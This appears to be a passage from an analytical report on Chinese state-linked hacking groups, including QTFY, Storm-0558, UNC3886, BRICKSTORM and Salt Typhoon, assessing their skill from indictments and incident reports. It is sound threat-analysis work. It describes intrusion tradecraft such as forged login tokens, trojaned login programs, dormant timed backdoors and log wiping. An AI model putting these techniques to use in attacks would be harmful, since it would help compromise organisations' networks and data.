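The most detailed recent case concerns a supplier. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized web addresses that two hacking platforms depended on. An FBI affidavit unsealed in southern California attributed both platforms to QTFY, a group employed by the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei. The same day, the FBI, the NSA and the US military hacking unit CNMF published an advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

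Nanjing Xinjiuwei dates from 2018. Some of its hackers had served in the PLA and found contracts through old contacts. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), citing the affidavit, reported that the MSS and the PLA were the main users of the company's platforms. The FBI said the company also had customers outside the government. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) called it a front company, but it had its own products, several clients and larger companies as partners, so it looks more like a real business that depended on state work.

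QTFY's partners connect it to other known cases. One, an MSS unit, had also dealt with a Sichuan company associated with Salt Typhoon, the cluster behind a series of telephone network intrusions. Another MSS unit, in Guangxi, had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. A third partner was the Jilin branch of the state software-testing centre that gave the MSS early access to information about software flaws. The advisory does not say that QTFY received any flaws this way.

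QTFY also dealt with freelancers. Its members bought and sold exploits, malware and access to compromised networks. They took part as attackers in authorised exercises against China's own critical infrastructure. In September 2024, directly after one of these exercises, they used three zero-days in an edge device made by the US company Ivanti. The timing suggests they may have got the exploits at the exercise or from people they met there, but they could also have found the flaws themselves.

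#### Two platforms

QScan looked for ways into computer systems by sending scanning jobs to a pool of rented servers, mostly outside China, and collecting the results. It held more than 200 exploits, described as proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a flaw. It processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. QTFY also kept nearly a decade of scan results, so when a new flaw became public, it could look up who had the affected software. Knownsec's target database served the same purpose.

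QTRouter, the relay network, let a user choose a path through hijacked household devices, rented servers and a commercial proxy service, and come out near the victim. QTFY built at least three systems to manage the hijacked devices, which Greig reported were in more than 130 countries. Uren (2026) noted in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that QTFY bought expensive subscriptions to the proxy service. Researchers at the network company Lumen thought it did so because hijacking and maintaining more devices would have been harder.

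Traces from QTRouter show that Chinese government personnel used it in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan. They did not need to know how to build a relay network. A victim's logs would look much the same whether the operator was a QTFY engineer or a briefly trained police officer, which makes it harder to judge an operator's skill from relay traffic. Damon Rouse, one of the Lumen researchers, called QTFY a "quartermaster" in an interview with The Hacker News (2026).

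#### Eight years of attempts

The joint advisory lists 23 examples of QTFY's activity between May 2018 and June 2026. Eight were failed attempts to break into targets including the Department of Energy, a children's hospital and two election systems. These entries are unusually useful because i-Soon's files contain no comparable record of failures. But investigators chose the examples, so eight in 23 is not a reliable estimate of QTFY's failure rate.

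Almost all the flaws in the list were already known. QTFY attacked some within weeks of publication, such as the Log4j flaw of December 2021, and others a year or two later. Its largest theft came in May 2024, when it used a flaw in Check Point's gateways to copy data from over 300 organisations worldwide, including American defence contractors, banks and universities. Speed and a good list of addresses probably contributed more to this theft than rare knowledge did.

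QTFY tried to exploit a known flaw in NASA's VPN in August 2019 but failed because NASA had installed the fix, according to a footnote to the affidavit reported in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026). The Ivanti zero-days of September 2024 were harder to stop. The FBI lists intrusions at three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and an American maker of security devices.

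The footnote also contradicted the original announcement, in which the Justice Department had listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several departments as "victims". Two days later it changed the word to "targets" and explained that the affidavit described all of them as targeted but only some as compromised. The attempt on the Senate, in March 2026, had failed too. News reports from the first day, and later articles that copied them, therefore overstate the damage.

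#### How investigators found it

The FBI had been investigating the hackers since at least 2019, according to a CyberScoop article, although the article's headline summary said they had worked "undetected for more than eight years". In November 2019 a Gmail account with QTFY in its name received an abuse complaint from a sensitive American facility. The same account received another in August 2020, after an attack on a healthcare organisation, which included the line "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Abuse complaints usually go to whoever rented the server, so the hackers had presumably given that address to a hosting company.

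They kept using the name. The letters QT appear in the platforms and in many of the web addresses, and one address contained the name Xinjiuwei. Investigators also traced the NASA attempt to locations and email addresses in China, and found components of one botnet system on servers that anyone could browse.

The developers had written fixed web addresses into QScan and QTRouter, which needed them to communicate and to check who was logging in. Both platforms stopped working once the government took control of the addresses. More cautious programmers would have included a way to switch to new ones. But fixed addresses are convenient in a product that a company has to support for many customers, and they had caused no fatal problems for years. Uren expects the work to resume in some form. After the US disrupted another Chinese relay network in late 2023, a sister network more than doubled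 in size.

QTFY was good at building tools but poor at hiding its own identity, although QTRouter hid its users quite well. It is unclear whether QTFY could find flaws. It was not an elite team by the definitions used here, but it got into three national laboratories.

Windows Forum's *Integrity Tech Advisory* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Justice Department seized domains from a similar supplier, Integrity Technology Group. The domains were tied to MicroScan and FishHub. An accompanying advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), describes hackers who worked with the company's help. The eight flaws it lists became public between 2014 and 2023, and the hackers also tried common passwords on many accounts.

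### The cases side by side

| Case | Employer | Role of the accused | Hardest technique alleged | Mistake or trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 (2014) | PLA | Hackers and managers of web addresses | Targeted phishing with custom malware | Nickname in malware; office-hours activity |
| APT10 (2018) | Tianjin company working with the MSS | Hacker and recruiter; malware developer | Reaching clients through their IT providers | Bloggers had named Zhang |
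| APT41 (2020) | Chengdu 404 and associates | Company managers and hackers | Altering software before delivery | Boasts in private messages |
| APT40 (2021) | MSS in Hainan; front company | Three officers, one lead hacker | Hiding stolen data in pictures | Near-identical job advertisements |
| APT31 (2024) | MSS in Hubei; Wuhan front company | Hackers and contractors | Zero-day exploits | Bloggers had named the company |
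| i-Soon and freelancers (2025) | i-Soon, MPS, self-employed | Managers, technical staff, two officers, a hacker and a broker | Deep intrusions into government networks | i-Soon's leaked files |
| Hafnium (arrest 2025) | Shanghai companies working for the MSS | Two contract hackers | Zero-days in Exchange | Xu's trip to Italy led to arrest |
| QTFY (2026) | Nanjing Xinjiuwei | The group as a whole | Zero-days in an Ivanti device | Reused name and email account; fixed web addresses |

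An operator's employer is a poor guide to skill in this table. The soldiers of Unit 61398 were the clumsiest, while a company's managers carried out the most demanding attacks on software suppliers. The contractors differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the officers.

### Who ends up in an indictment

Prosecutors can only name people they can identify. A hacker who reuses a nickname for ten years is far more likely to appear in the table than one who never does, so the cases make Chinese hackers as a whole look more careless than they are. The evidence also tends to come from companies subject to American courts, such as email providers and domain registrars, so a team that avoids them leaves less to find. Skilled researchers are sometimes identified too. Guan Tianfeng, for example, was charged in December 2024 with developing the exploit for the Sophos firewalls. But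 the documents don't show how many equally skilled people were never identified.

The techniques in an indictment may also understate what the accused could do. Prosecutors need to prove a crime, and a phishing email that led to a stolen file is enough. They have reasons to leave out a more advanced method if describing it would reveal how investigators watched the hackers or help others copy the method. Readers can therefore infer more about hackers and their suppliers from an alleged zero-day than from the absence of one. The evidence is also often old. The APT40 charges of 2021 covered operations from 2011 to 2018, and some of those hackers have presumably improved or moved on.

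Defence lawyers have challenged very few of the allegations in court. Yu Pingan, a malware supplier from Shanghai whom the FBI arrested in Los Angeles, pleaded guilty in 2018. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, went to trial and received 20 years in prison, but the charges concerned the theft of aircraft-engine secrets mainly through recruited insiders rather than hacking. If Xu Zewei's case goes to trial, the defence can challenge his identification and the claims about who ordered the work. Most of the other defendants will probably never be tried, because China does not extradite its citizens.

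China's government rejects the accusations. In 2014 its Foreign Ministry called the charges against the PLA officers fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. After the QTFY announcement, an embassy spokesperson said that the US uses cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China" and to justify discriminatory restrictions on Chinese companies. Neither reply addresses particulars such as the Gmail account or the traces of officials using QTRouter. The Justice Department's correction is a better reason for caution, since the department had overstated its own agent's affidavit. Where a press release and an affidavit differ, the affidavit deserves more trust because the agent who signed it can be prosecuted for lying.

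## Incident reports of intrusions that took rare skill

Investigators can often work out what hackers did during an intrusion, and therefore what they must have known, even though they can seldom say which individuals carried it out. Four cases documented in this way are the best evidence that some Chinese teams are exceptionally good. The threat clusters involved, Storm-0558, UNC3886, UNC5221 and Volt Typhoon, were good at different things.

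### Forged passes to Microsoft's email

In June 2023 security staff at the US State Department noticed odd activity in the department's email, which Microsoft hosts. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had been reading American officials' mail for about a month. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study serious incidents. According to the review, the intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

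Storm-0558 forged login tokens, which let it read email without passwords. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, which works like a temporary pass, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The email service checks the signature and lets the holder in. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to sign its own tokens. That key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, so it should not have opened government or business mail. But Microsoft's email developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

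The Storm-0558 hackers had to know in detail how Microsoft's login system worked, write software that produced valid login tokens, and discover that business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft guesses that they discovered the flaw in the mailboxes by trial and error. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) dates that flaw to 2022. The company suspects that the hackers stole the key in 2021, when they used an engineer's account to get into its corporate network. If so, they stole the key before it could open business mail and kept it until it could.

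How they got the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which the engineer's account could access. Six months later it admitted that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. This uncertainty makes the hackers' skill harder to judge. Breaking into Microsoft's isolated signing system would take extraordinary skill, while spotting a key in a misplaced file would mostly take persistence and knowing what to look for.

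The group's history supports a high rating. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009 (Operation Aurora) and stole secrets from the login-security company RSA in 2011. A team with that record would have specialised in login systems for well over a decade.

The group was less impressive at hiding in 2023. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group had used more sophisticated covert networks before, and that an earlier disruption had apparently forced it onto servers easier to identify. After Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, the hackers almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. Those emails alone would look like the work of ordinary operators.

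The State Department caught the hackers because it had paid for a licence that recorded every access to a mailbox, and because its staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to pick out unusual entries. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but someone investigated. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, later reproduced most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving these entries. Any victim that kept and read the records could therefore have detected the intrusion, but few if any besides the State Department had bought them.

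The case is strong evidence of skill in finding flaws and building tools, but weaker evidence of skill in keeping access, since the longest known access to a mailbox lasted a little over six weeks.

### Underneath the security software

Large organisations usually run many simulated computers, called virtual machines, on each physical computer. A program called a hypervisor creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Security software normally runs inside the virtual machines and cannot detect activity in the hypervisor. In September 2022 Mandiant found malware in hypervisors, and has tracked the group responsible, UNC3886, ever since. Marvi, Slaybaugh and colleagues (2023) explained in *VMware ESXi Zero-Day Used by Chinese Espionage Actor* that some state hackers had moved to hypervisors and network devices, which generally cannot run monitoring tools, because those tools had become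 better at catching malware on ordinary computers.

*Cloaked and Covert* (Boonyakarn, Chew and colleagues, 2024) reports that UNC3886 used at least four zero-days, three in VMware virtualisation products and one in Fortinet firewalls. The group had been exploiting one of the VMware flaws since late 2021, about two years before a fix came out. Another VMware flaw let the hackers run commands inside a virtual machine from the hypervisor without logging in to the virtual machine. They left ways back in at several levels, so that if defenders cleaned the virtual machines, the hackers could return through the hypervisor or a firewall. On some servers they replaced the administrators' login program with a version that recorded passwords, and set the update system to skip that program so that a routine update would not remove their version.

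The same hackers also used two free rootkits, which they modified, and a backdoor that APT41 has too. In January 2023 they exploited a Fortinet flaw that was already public. Boonyakarn and colleagues write that the group used three of its zero-days only where it could not get valid passwords. This is sensible, since every use of a zero-day risks exposing it.

UNC3886 made a few mistakes. Analysts recovered deleted records of its network scans from a disk, and two samples of one rootkit had the same hidden administrator name and password.

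In 2024 the group's backdoors were found on routers made by Juniper Networks. SecurityWeek's *Mandiant Uncovers Custom Backdoors on End-of-Life Juniper Routers* reports that they got past a mechanism that should stop the router from running altered files. Few people outside the manufacturer know the routers' operating system well enough to do this. The hackers did start from a public tool, though, adapting TinyShell in several versions, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues intrusions. The Record's *China continues cyberattacks on routers, this time targeting Juniper Networks devices* notes that the routers were past the end of their supported life, so their owners should already have replaced them.

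Singapore is a better test because the defenders there were alert. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes how the group attacked all four of the country's major telephone companies. The group used a zero-day to get past one company's firewall and, in another instance, used rootkits to stay hidden. The companies detected the attacks themselves, and more than 100 government specialists then joined an operation that lasted over eleven months. The hackers took a small amount of technical data and reached a few critical systems, but the agency found no sign that they had taken customer records or interrupted service.

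Teo (2026), the minister responsible, warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that such hackers would not easily give up trying to return. Singapore's government has some interest in describing the attacker as formidable and the defence as successful. Neither account gives the time between break-in and discovery. Still, the outcome suggests that a team this skilled can get into a well-defended network but fail to get much out of it.

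### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that Mandiant has found at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and other technology businesses. Mandiant has been responding to these intrusions since March 2025 and attributes them to UNC5221 and "closely related" clusters. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers had gone undetected for 393 days on average.

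The intruders chose their victims cleverly. A company that provides software over the internet may hold its customers' data and have a route into their networks, and its source code can help hackers find new zero-days. They downloaded code from internal repositories and read the email of developers, system administrators, and people whose work mattered to the Chinese government.

The hackers installed BRICKSTORM on appliances, which are closed devices that usually cannot run monitoring software and that many owners do not fully list. From there they logged in to the servers that manage virtual machines, probably with passwords their malware had captured. In at least two cases they copied whole virtual machines that held the organisation's most important passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never started, and they deleted the copies soon afterwards.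 This technique uses a standard function rather than a software flaw, and other hackers have used it the same way, but it requires a clear idea of what the defenders can and cannot see.

Their tradecraft was the best in any of these cases. Mandiant never found the same malware sample or control address at two victims. The hackers had removed BRICKSTORM from several victims, and investigators could tell it had been there only from old backups. At one organisation, after the investigation had begun, they installed a new copy with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. They were evidently watching the investigation and planning to outlast it.

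The operators still kept office hours, copying virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. The soldiers of Unit 61398 had given themselves away in much the same way ten years earlier.

BRICKSTORM shows how well the hackers could hide and keep access, but it is weaker evidence of their skill at finding flaws. In many cases the victim's records had expired, so nobody could tell how the hackers had entered. Mandiant established that they used a zero-day in at least one case.

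In February 2026, *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) reported that a cluster called UNC6201, which overlaps with UNC5221, had been exploiting a zero-day in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, but it was simple. Dell had left a fixed administrator password in the product's configuration files, and finding it may have taken little more than getting a copy of the product and reading those files. Flaws are called zero-days because of who knew about them, regardless of how much skill it took to find them.

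The other case took more expertise. On 29 August UNC5221, which Google now also calls Armory Castle, exploited a zero-day in a BeyondTrust appliance that IT staff use to repair computers remotely. *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes Mandiant's finding that the hackers had "a deep understanding of BeyondTrust appliance internals". They used the manufacturer's proprietary tools, extracted every password stored on the device, and altered files that survive a restart or a configuration reset. *Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) adds that they deployed custom malware and deleted logs. Even if someone else supplied the exploit, the hackers would have needed to know the product well to do the rest.

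### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon invented much less. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023, and in February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were in energy, water, transport and telecommunications, the sectors Teo listed. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

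The group got in through edge devices, using both known flaws and zero-days. It then used hardly any malware, relying instead on valid accounts and the administrative programs already on the victims' machines, a practice called living off the land. It studied each organisation's network and staff in advance, and in some cases it seems to have avoided logging in outside the account owner's normal working hours, when a login might have set off an alert.

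A competent system administrator could do most of this. Doing it for five years without a careless login or a theft that somebody notices is much harder. Some of that patience probably comes from the employer. i-Soon was paid by the mailbox and had to keep finding things to sell, so its staff could hardly have spent years staying hidden in a water company's network. Hackers with a steady budget and a long-term assignment can wait that long, whether or not they are more talented.

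Many of the victims were also easy to hide from. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that hackers were in its network only when the FBI called in November 2023. The security company Dragos found that the hackers had been there for more than 300 days. A utility of that size does not have a security team like the State Department's.

Volt Typhoon's intrusions therefore show discipline, while UNC3886's show technical invention. Manufacturers can eventually fix the flaws that UNC3886 exploits, but they have nothing to fix when Volt Typhoon logs in with a real account and runs the victim's own programs. Defenders can stop that only by noticing that the account is behaving oddly. UNC3886 more clearly fits this report's definition of an elite team. Volt Typhoon meets the requirement of staying hidden, but its best-documented successes were not in well-defended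 networks.

### Ten years in an isolated network

In the longest intrusion to come to light in 2026, a group that the security company Sygnia calls Velvet Ant had kept access to a large organisation's isolated network since 2016. Sygnia revealed the intrusion in June. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026) reports that the hackers replaced the parts of the Linux operating system that check users' identities with altered versions, and recorded the passwords that people typed. This would also have given them the new passwords whenever people changed them.

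An isolated network is hard to get into and awkward to take data out of. Once a hacker is inside, the isolation may help, because the owners trust the barrier and look less closely at what happens behind it. Ten years is longer than most organisations keep a computer, so the hackers probably had to move to new machines several times, risking a mistake with each move.

### What time undetected can measure

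How long teams stayed hidden may not be a reliable way to rank them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time from break-in to detection was 14 days across all intrusions, 122 days for espionage and nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. Ransomware gangs bring the overall median down because they announce themselves to demand payment, so espionage groups would have a longer median even if they were no better at hiding. The BRICKSTORM figure is also an average, which a few very long intrusions can raise a lot, while the other two are medians. The overall median rose from 11 days the year before, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans hired as IT workers under false identities. A different mix of cases can therefore change the median without anyone becoming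 more skilful.

How long an intruder lasts also depends on the defender's habits. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. An intruder on an unmonitored device may last a year with little effort, while an excellent one may last only six weeks if a customer like the State Department happens to be checking. UNC5221 averaged over a year in the BRICKSTORM cases, but BeyondTrust's engineers were on its trail about a month after the August attack. They were quicker because a newly public attack on another manufacturer's devices had led them to start looking on 27 September, not because the hackers had become less skilled.

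Time undetected is a useful measure mainly when the victim was looking for intruders, so the eleven-month struggle in Singapore is better evidence of persistence than a much longer stay in a network without a security team. The BRICKSTORM hackers' stay is similarly impressive because some of their victims were technology companies, and at least one intruder carried on after the investigators arrived.

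### How much the victims helped

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage. It had no automatic alarm for old keys, and the 2016 key, due for retirement in March 2021, still worked two years later. The forged passes would have failed if Microsoft had retired the key on time. The hackers could have opened only consumer accounts if the email developers had checked the type of key. Microsoft could also have detected passes that it had never issued. Other large cloud companies had controls that would have blocked or detected the attack.

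The Board's findings about Microsoft don't show that the hackers were ordinary, because its job was to find out what Microsoft should have done. As far as anyone knows, no other group used the key or discovered that it gave access to business email. The FBI and CISA both told the Board that the hackers were highly sophisticated, especially in their knowledge of login systems.

Almost every successful intrusion depends on somebody's mistake, so a mistake alone is little evidence of how skilled the hackers were. The expertise they needed to exploit it is better evidence. Anyone who read the Dell password could log in with it, but someone who came across Microsoft's signing key would still have had to recognise it, forge working authentication tokens and test where they were valid. The old Juniper routers fall between the two, because their owners' neglect made them easier targets but the hackers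 still had to write the backdoors.

Much of the blame in the BRICKSTORM cases belongs to the manufacturers, whose appliances cannot run monitoring software. Customers could have kept logs for longer, but many could not have inspected the devices properly.

### A few teams or many

These clusters may not be separate teams. UNC5221, UNC6201 and others have all used BRICKSTORM. Many people treat UNC5221 as another name for Silk Typhoon (also called Hafnium), but Google's analysts currently consider them separate. UNC3886 shares a backdoor with APT41. Storm-0558 overlaps slightly with APT31, though Microsoft is confident that it is a distinct group.

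One explanation is that several groups share a supplier. Martin (2026) reported in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* that at least four groups, most with links to Chinese state intelligence, used the same Chrome exploit kit in August and September 2026. If BRICKSTORM also comes from a shared supplier, the three clusters that look like elite teams might be customers of varying ability who get their tools from one skilled developer.

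But some of the skill in these cases would be hard to buy. A supplier can sell a backdoor, but the customer has to decide to put a timer on it because investigators have arrived. UNC3886's long use of the VMware flaw also suggests that it found the flaw itself or had close ties to whoever did, because exploits that pass through many hands tend to be noticed sooner. Storm-0558's years of work on login systems required different knowledge from UNC3886's work on hypervisors and routers. The two groups could be departments of one large organisation, but they are probably not the same few people.

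The evidence therefore suggests that several groups come close to the definition of an elite team, but it does not show that each group could do everything in that definition unaided. It also does not indicate how many merely good teams exist, because investigators write long reports about the cases that impress them.

### The intrusions nobody found

These reports cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, and often a slightly more careful team or a slightly less careful victim would have kept them hidden. Without the State Department's extra logs and home-made alert, Storm-0558 might have gone on reading mail for months, and the other 21 organisations would have had no reason to suspect anything. Investigators found some BRICKSTORM infections only because the victim had kept a backup from before the hackers cleaned up.

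The most skilled intrusions may therefore be missing from the public evidence, as they are from the indictments. Most of the missing intrusions could still be ordinary, because a hacker with average skills and a stolen password can also go unnoticed for years in an organisation that never looks, and such organisations far outnumber well-defended ones. Other intrusions are missing because the victims know about them and keep quiet. Singapore waited almost seven months after naming UNC3886 before it said which companies the group had attacked.

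The intrusions that do become public have often been going on for years by then. The Velvet Ant intrusion began in 2016, and anyone who assessed China's hackers in 2020 still did not know about it.

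## Incident reports of intrusions that succeeded with ordinary methods

In 2024 American investigators found Chinese hackers, from a threat cluster called Salt Typhoon, in the networks of at least nine large telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, recounts that the hackers allegedly gained access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office, and of several Democratic leaders. Officials called it one of the worst espionage cases in recent American history. Salt Typhoon is not known to have used any zero-days in these intrusions.

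The Salt Typhoon campaign extended well beyond the nine American telecoms usually counted as victims. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to hundreds of compromised companies, including the satellite operator Viasat. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* counts at least a dozen American telecoms, plus the National Guard networks of several states. Recorded Future saw the group target more than 1,000 Cisco devices around the world, though many of those attempts may have failed. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025), a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries, says the activity began in 2021 or earlier and also affected governments, hotels, transport companies and military networks. Chinese intelligence could use records from all of these to work out whom a person talks to and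 where they go.

### The way in

Cisco made many of the affected routers. In February 2025 its threat-research unit, Talos, reported that in all but one of the incidents it had investigated, the hackers had logged in to the Cisco devices with valid passwords. In the remaining incident, they had probably used a flaw from 2018, for which Cisco had long offered a fix. Once inside, they copied the devices' configuration files, some of which contained poorly protected passwords, and recorded login traffic to collect more. They also used one telecom's equipment to reach another's, since companies with connected networks tend to trust each other's traffic.

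The joint advisory puts more weight on flaws. It reports that the hackers were having "considerable success" with published flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that nobody had seen them use a zero-day. The flaws it lists date from 2018 to 2024 and affect products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Two are Cisco flaws that Cisco Talos could not connect to the group six months earlier. The agencies' larger number of cases may explain the difference, but Cisco also has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on its customers' passwords.

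Both accounts describe ordinary methods, but neither fully explains the break-ins. Cisco Talos did not know in every case how the hackers had obtained the first passwords, and the agencies called how they first got in a "critical information gap". Because routers keep few records and the hackers routinely wiped logs, they could have used a zero-day somewhere without leaving a trace. But they had little need for one while so many devices lacked fixes that were years old.

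### "Highly sophisticated" or "basic"

SecurityWeek's *Cisco Details ‘Salt Typhoon’ Network Hopping, Credential Theft Tactics* described Salt Typhoon's use of old flaws, stolen logins and "basic" use of programs already on the victims' devices. Cisco Talos, whose findings the article summarised, called Salt Typhoon "highly sophisticated". ASD's ACSC (2025), the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, also wrote of "sophisticated threats" when it published the joint advisory.

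The disagreement is more about the word "sophisticated" than about the facts. Cisco Talos based its judgement on the careful choice of targets, the depth of the access, the hackers' technical knowledge and the patience needed for such a long campaign. Most people who hear that hackers were sophisticated think instead of how they broke in.

The hackers' knowledge of telephone networks is the best evidence of skill. Kutscher describes how a cluster that largely matches Salt Typhoon identified the machines carrying the most valuable traffic, moved to them, and copied the traffic using the manufacturers' built-in maintenance functions. The hackers kept their riskier actions to parts of the network where an alarm was least likely. In some of Cisco's cases, they changed a switch's internal address so that other devices would accept connections from it. People who had only broken into office computers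 would not have known to do this. The hackers also kept access to one network for more than three years.

Their tools were less remarkable. They wrote a program that Cisco Talos named JumbledPath. It records traffic on a remote router through a chain of other machines and tries to erase the logs along the way. The program suited the job well, but a competent programmer who understood networks could have written it.

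They were also careless at times. They often used the same number for the access rules they added to routers and opened ports in a recognisable pattern, so the agencies could tell defenders what to search for. The BRICKSTORM hackers avoided such repetition. DomainTools found that Salt Typhoon had registered web addresses under invented American identities that outsiders could track.

On this evidence Salt Typhoon does not meet the definition of an elite team, because nobody has shown that it can find unknown flaws. It was still far better at working inside a network than most ordinary operators. "Highly sophisticated" is a fair description of that work, but it also makes a telephone company that failed to stop the intrusion, and the agency that oversees it, look better. CISA's press release used the safer phrase "deliberate and sustained", which is accurate even if the hackers were merely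 organised.

### The companies

In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, which it said was directly involved in Salt Typhoon. The joint advisory also named Juxinhe, along with Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. It says the three companies supply products and services to China's intelligence services, including several units of both the PLA and the MSS. The telecom breaches were therefore at least partly the work of contractors.

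Sanctions are weaker evidence than an indictment because they don't need a grand jury's approval, and the Treasury published few details of how it reached its conclusion. The sanctions also don't establish who did the hacking, since "products and services" could mean a team of hackers or tools that the companies sold to officers who did the hacking themselves. DomainTools also reports working ties to i-Soon, which it describes as a supplier of rented servers, technical support and registered web addresses. If several companies contributed, the network experts who worked on the routers and the person who carelessly registered the addresses may have worked separately.

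DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that a congressional inquiry found another connection, this one to a large Chinese state-owned carrier whose network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This shows the path the traffic took, but not that anyone at the carrier knew about it.

### APT40 and the race to use new flaws

Using known flaws also takes some skill, and some groups are much better at it than others. In July 2024 agencies from eight countries described the methods of APT40, the Hainan group whose MSS managers were charged in 2021. The *APT40 Advisory* from ASD's ACSC says that the group, like QTFY, surveys networks in advance so that it can act when a new flaw becomes public. It then adapts a published demonstration of the flaw and attacks. The agencies expected it to do this "within hours or days" for important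 flaws. The group also still succeeded with flaws from 2017.

Turning a demonstration of a flaw into a reliable attack within a day requires programmers who understand the flaw. i-Soon's founders decided to wait for somebody else to do it. APT40 and i-Soon would both count as users of known flaws, but APT40 would reach victims who were still testing the fix, while i-Soon would reach only those who had neglected it for months.

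One of the advisory's case studies doesn't fit its main theme. In July 2022 APT40 found a web application that an unnamed organisation had built for its own use. The hackers explored it, concentrated on one function and eventually placed their own files on the server. Nobody else had the software, so the flaw couldn't have been on any published list and the hackers must have found it themselves. Software that a company writes for itself is often poorly tested, so this was much easier than finding a flaw in a major product. They then used a free tool and stolen passwords, one of which someone had probably left inside a program. Firewalls stopped them from reaching the internal network by the same route. They kept their access until September, when the organisation blocked their address, several weeks after the Australian agency had warned it.

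APT40's speed was notable in 2024, but many attackers are now as fast. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that two China-linked groups had launched attacks within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure. But when a flaw had a public demonstration, 88 per cent of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw, across all attackers, came within 48 hours. So a fast attack on a new flaw is no longer good evidence that a team is unusually capable.

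### How intruders first get in

Verizon and Mandiant publish yearly figures on how intrusions begin, which might be a better guide than individual cases to how much Chinese hackers depend on ordinary methods. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the Verizon survey's 19 years. Security Point Break (2026) gives the share for each, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has some figures for China-linked groups alone.

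| Source | Whose activity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Security Point Break, on Verizon's data | All attackers, November 2024 to October 2025 | Exploited flaws began 31% of breaches (20% a year earlier); stolen passwords 13% |
| Kutscher, on Mandiant's cases | All attackers, 2025 | Exploited flaws 32%; voice phishing 11%; stolen passwords 9%; email phishing 6% |
| CrowdStrike | China-linked groups, 2025 | 67% of the flaws they used gave immediate access; 40% were in edge devices |

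The first two rows are mostly about criminals. The third is about Chinese groups, but its percentages are shares of the flaws they used, not of their break-ins. A flaw that opened one network counts as much as a flaw that opened 300. The table therefore does not show how often Chinese hackers get in with a stolen password.

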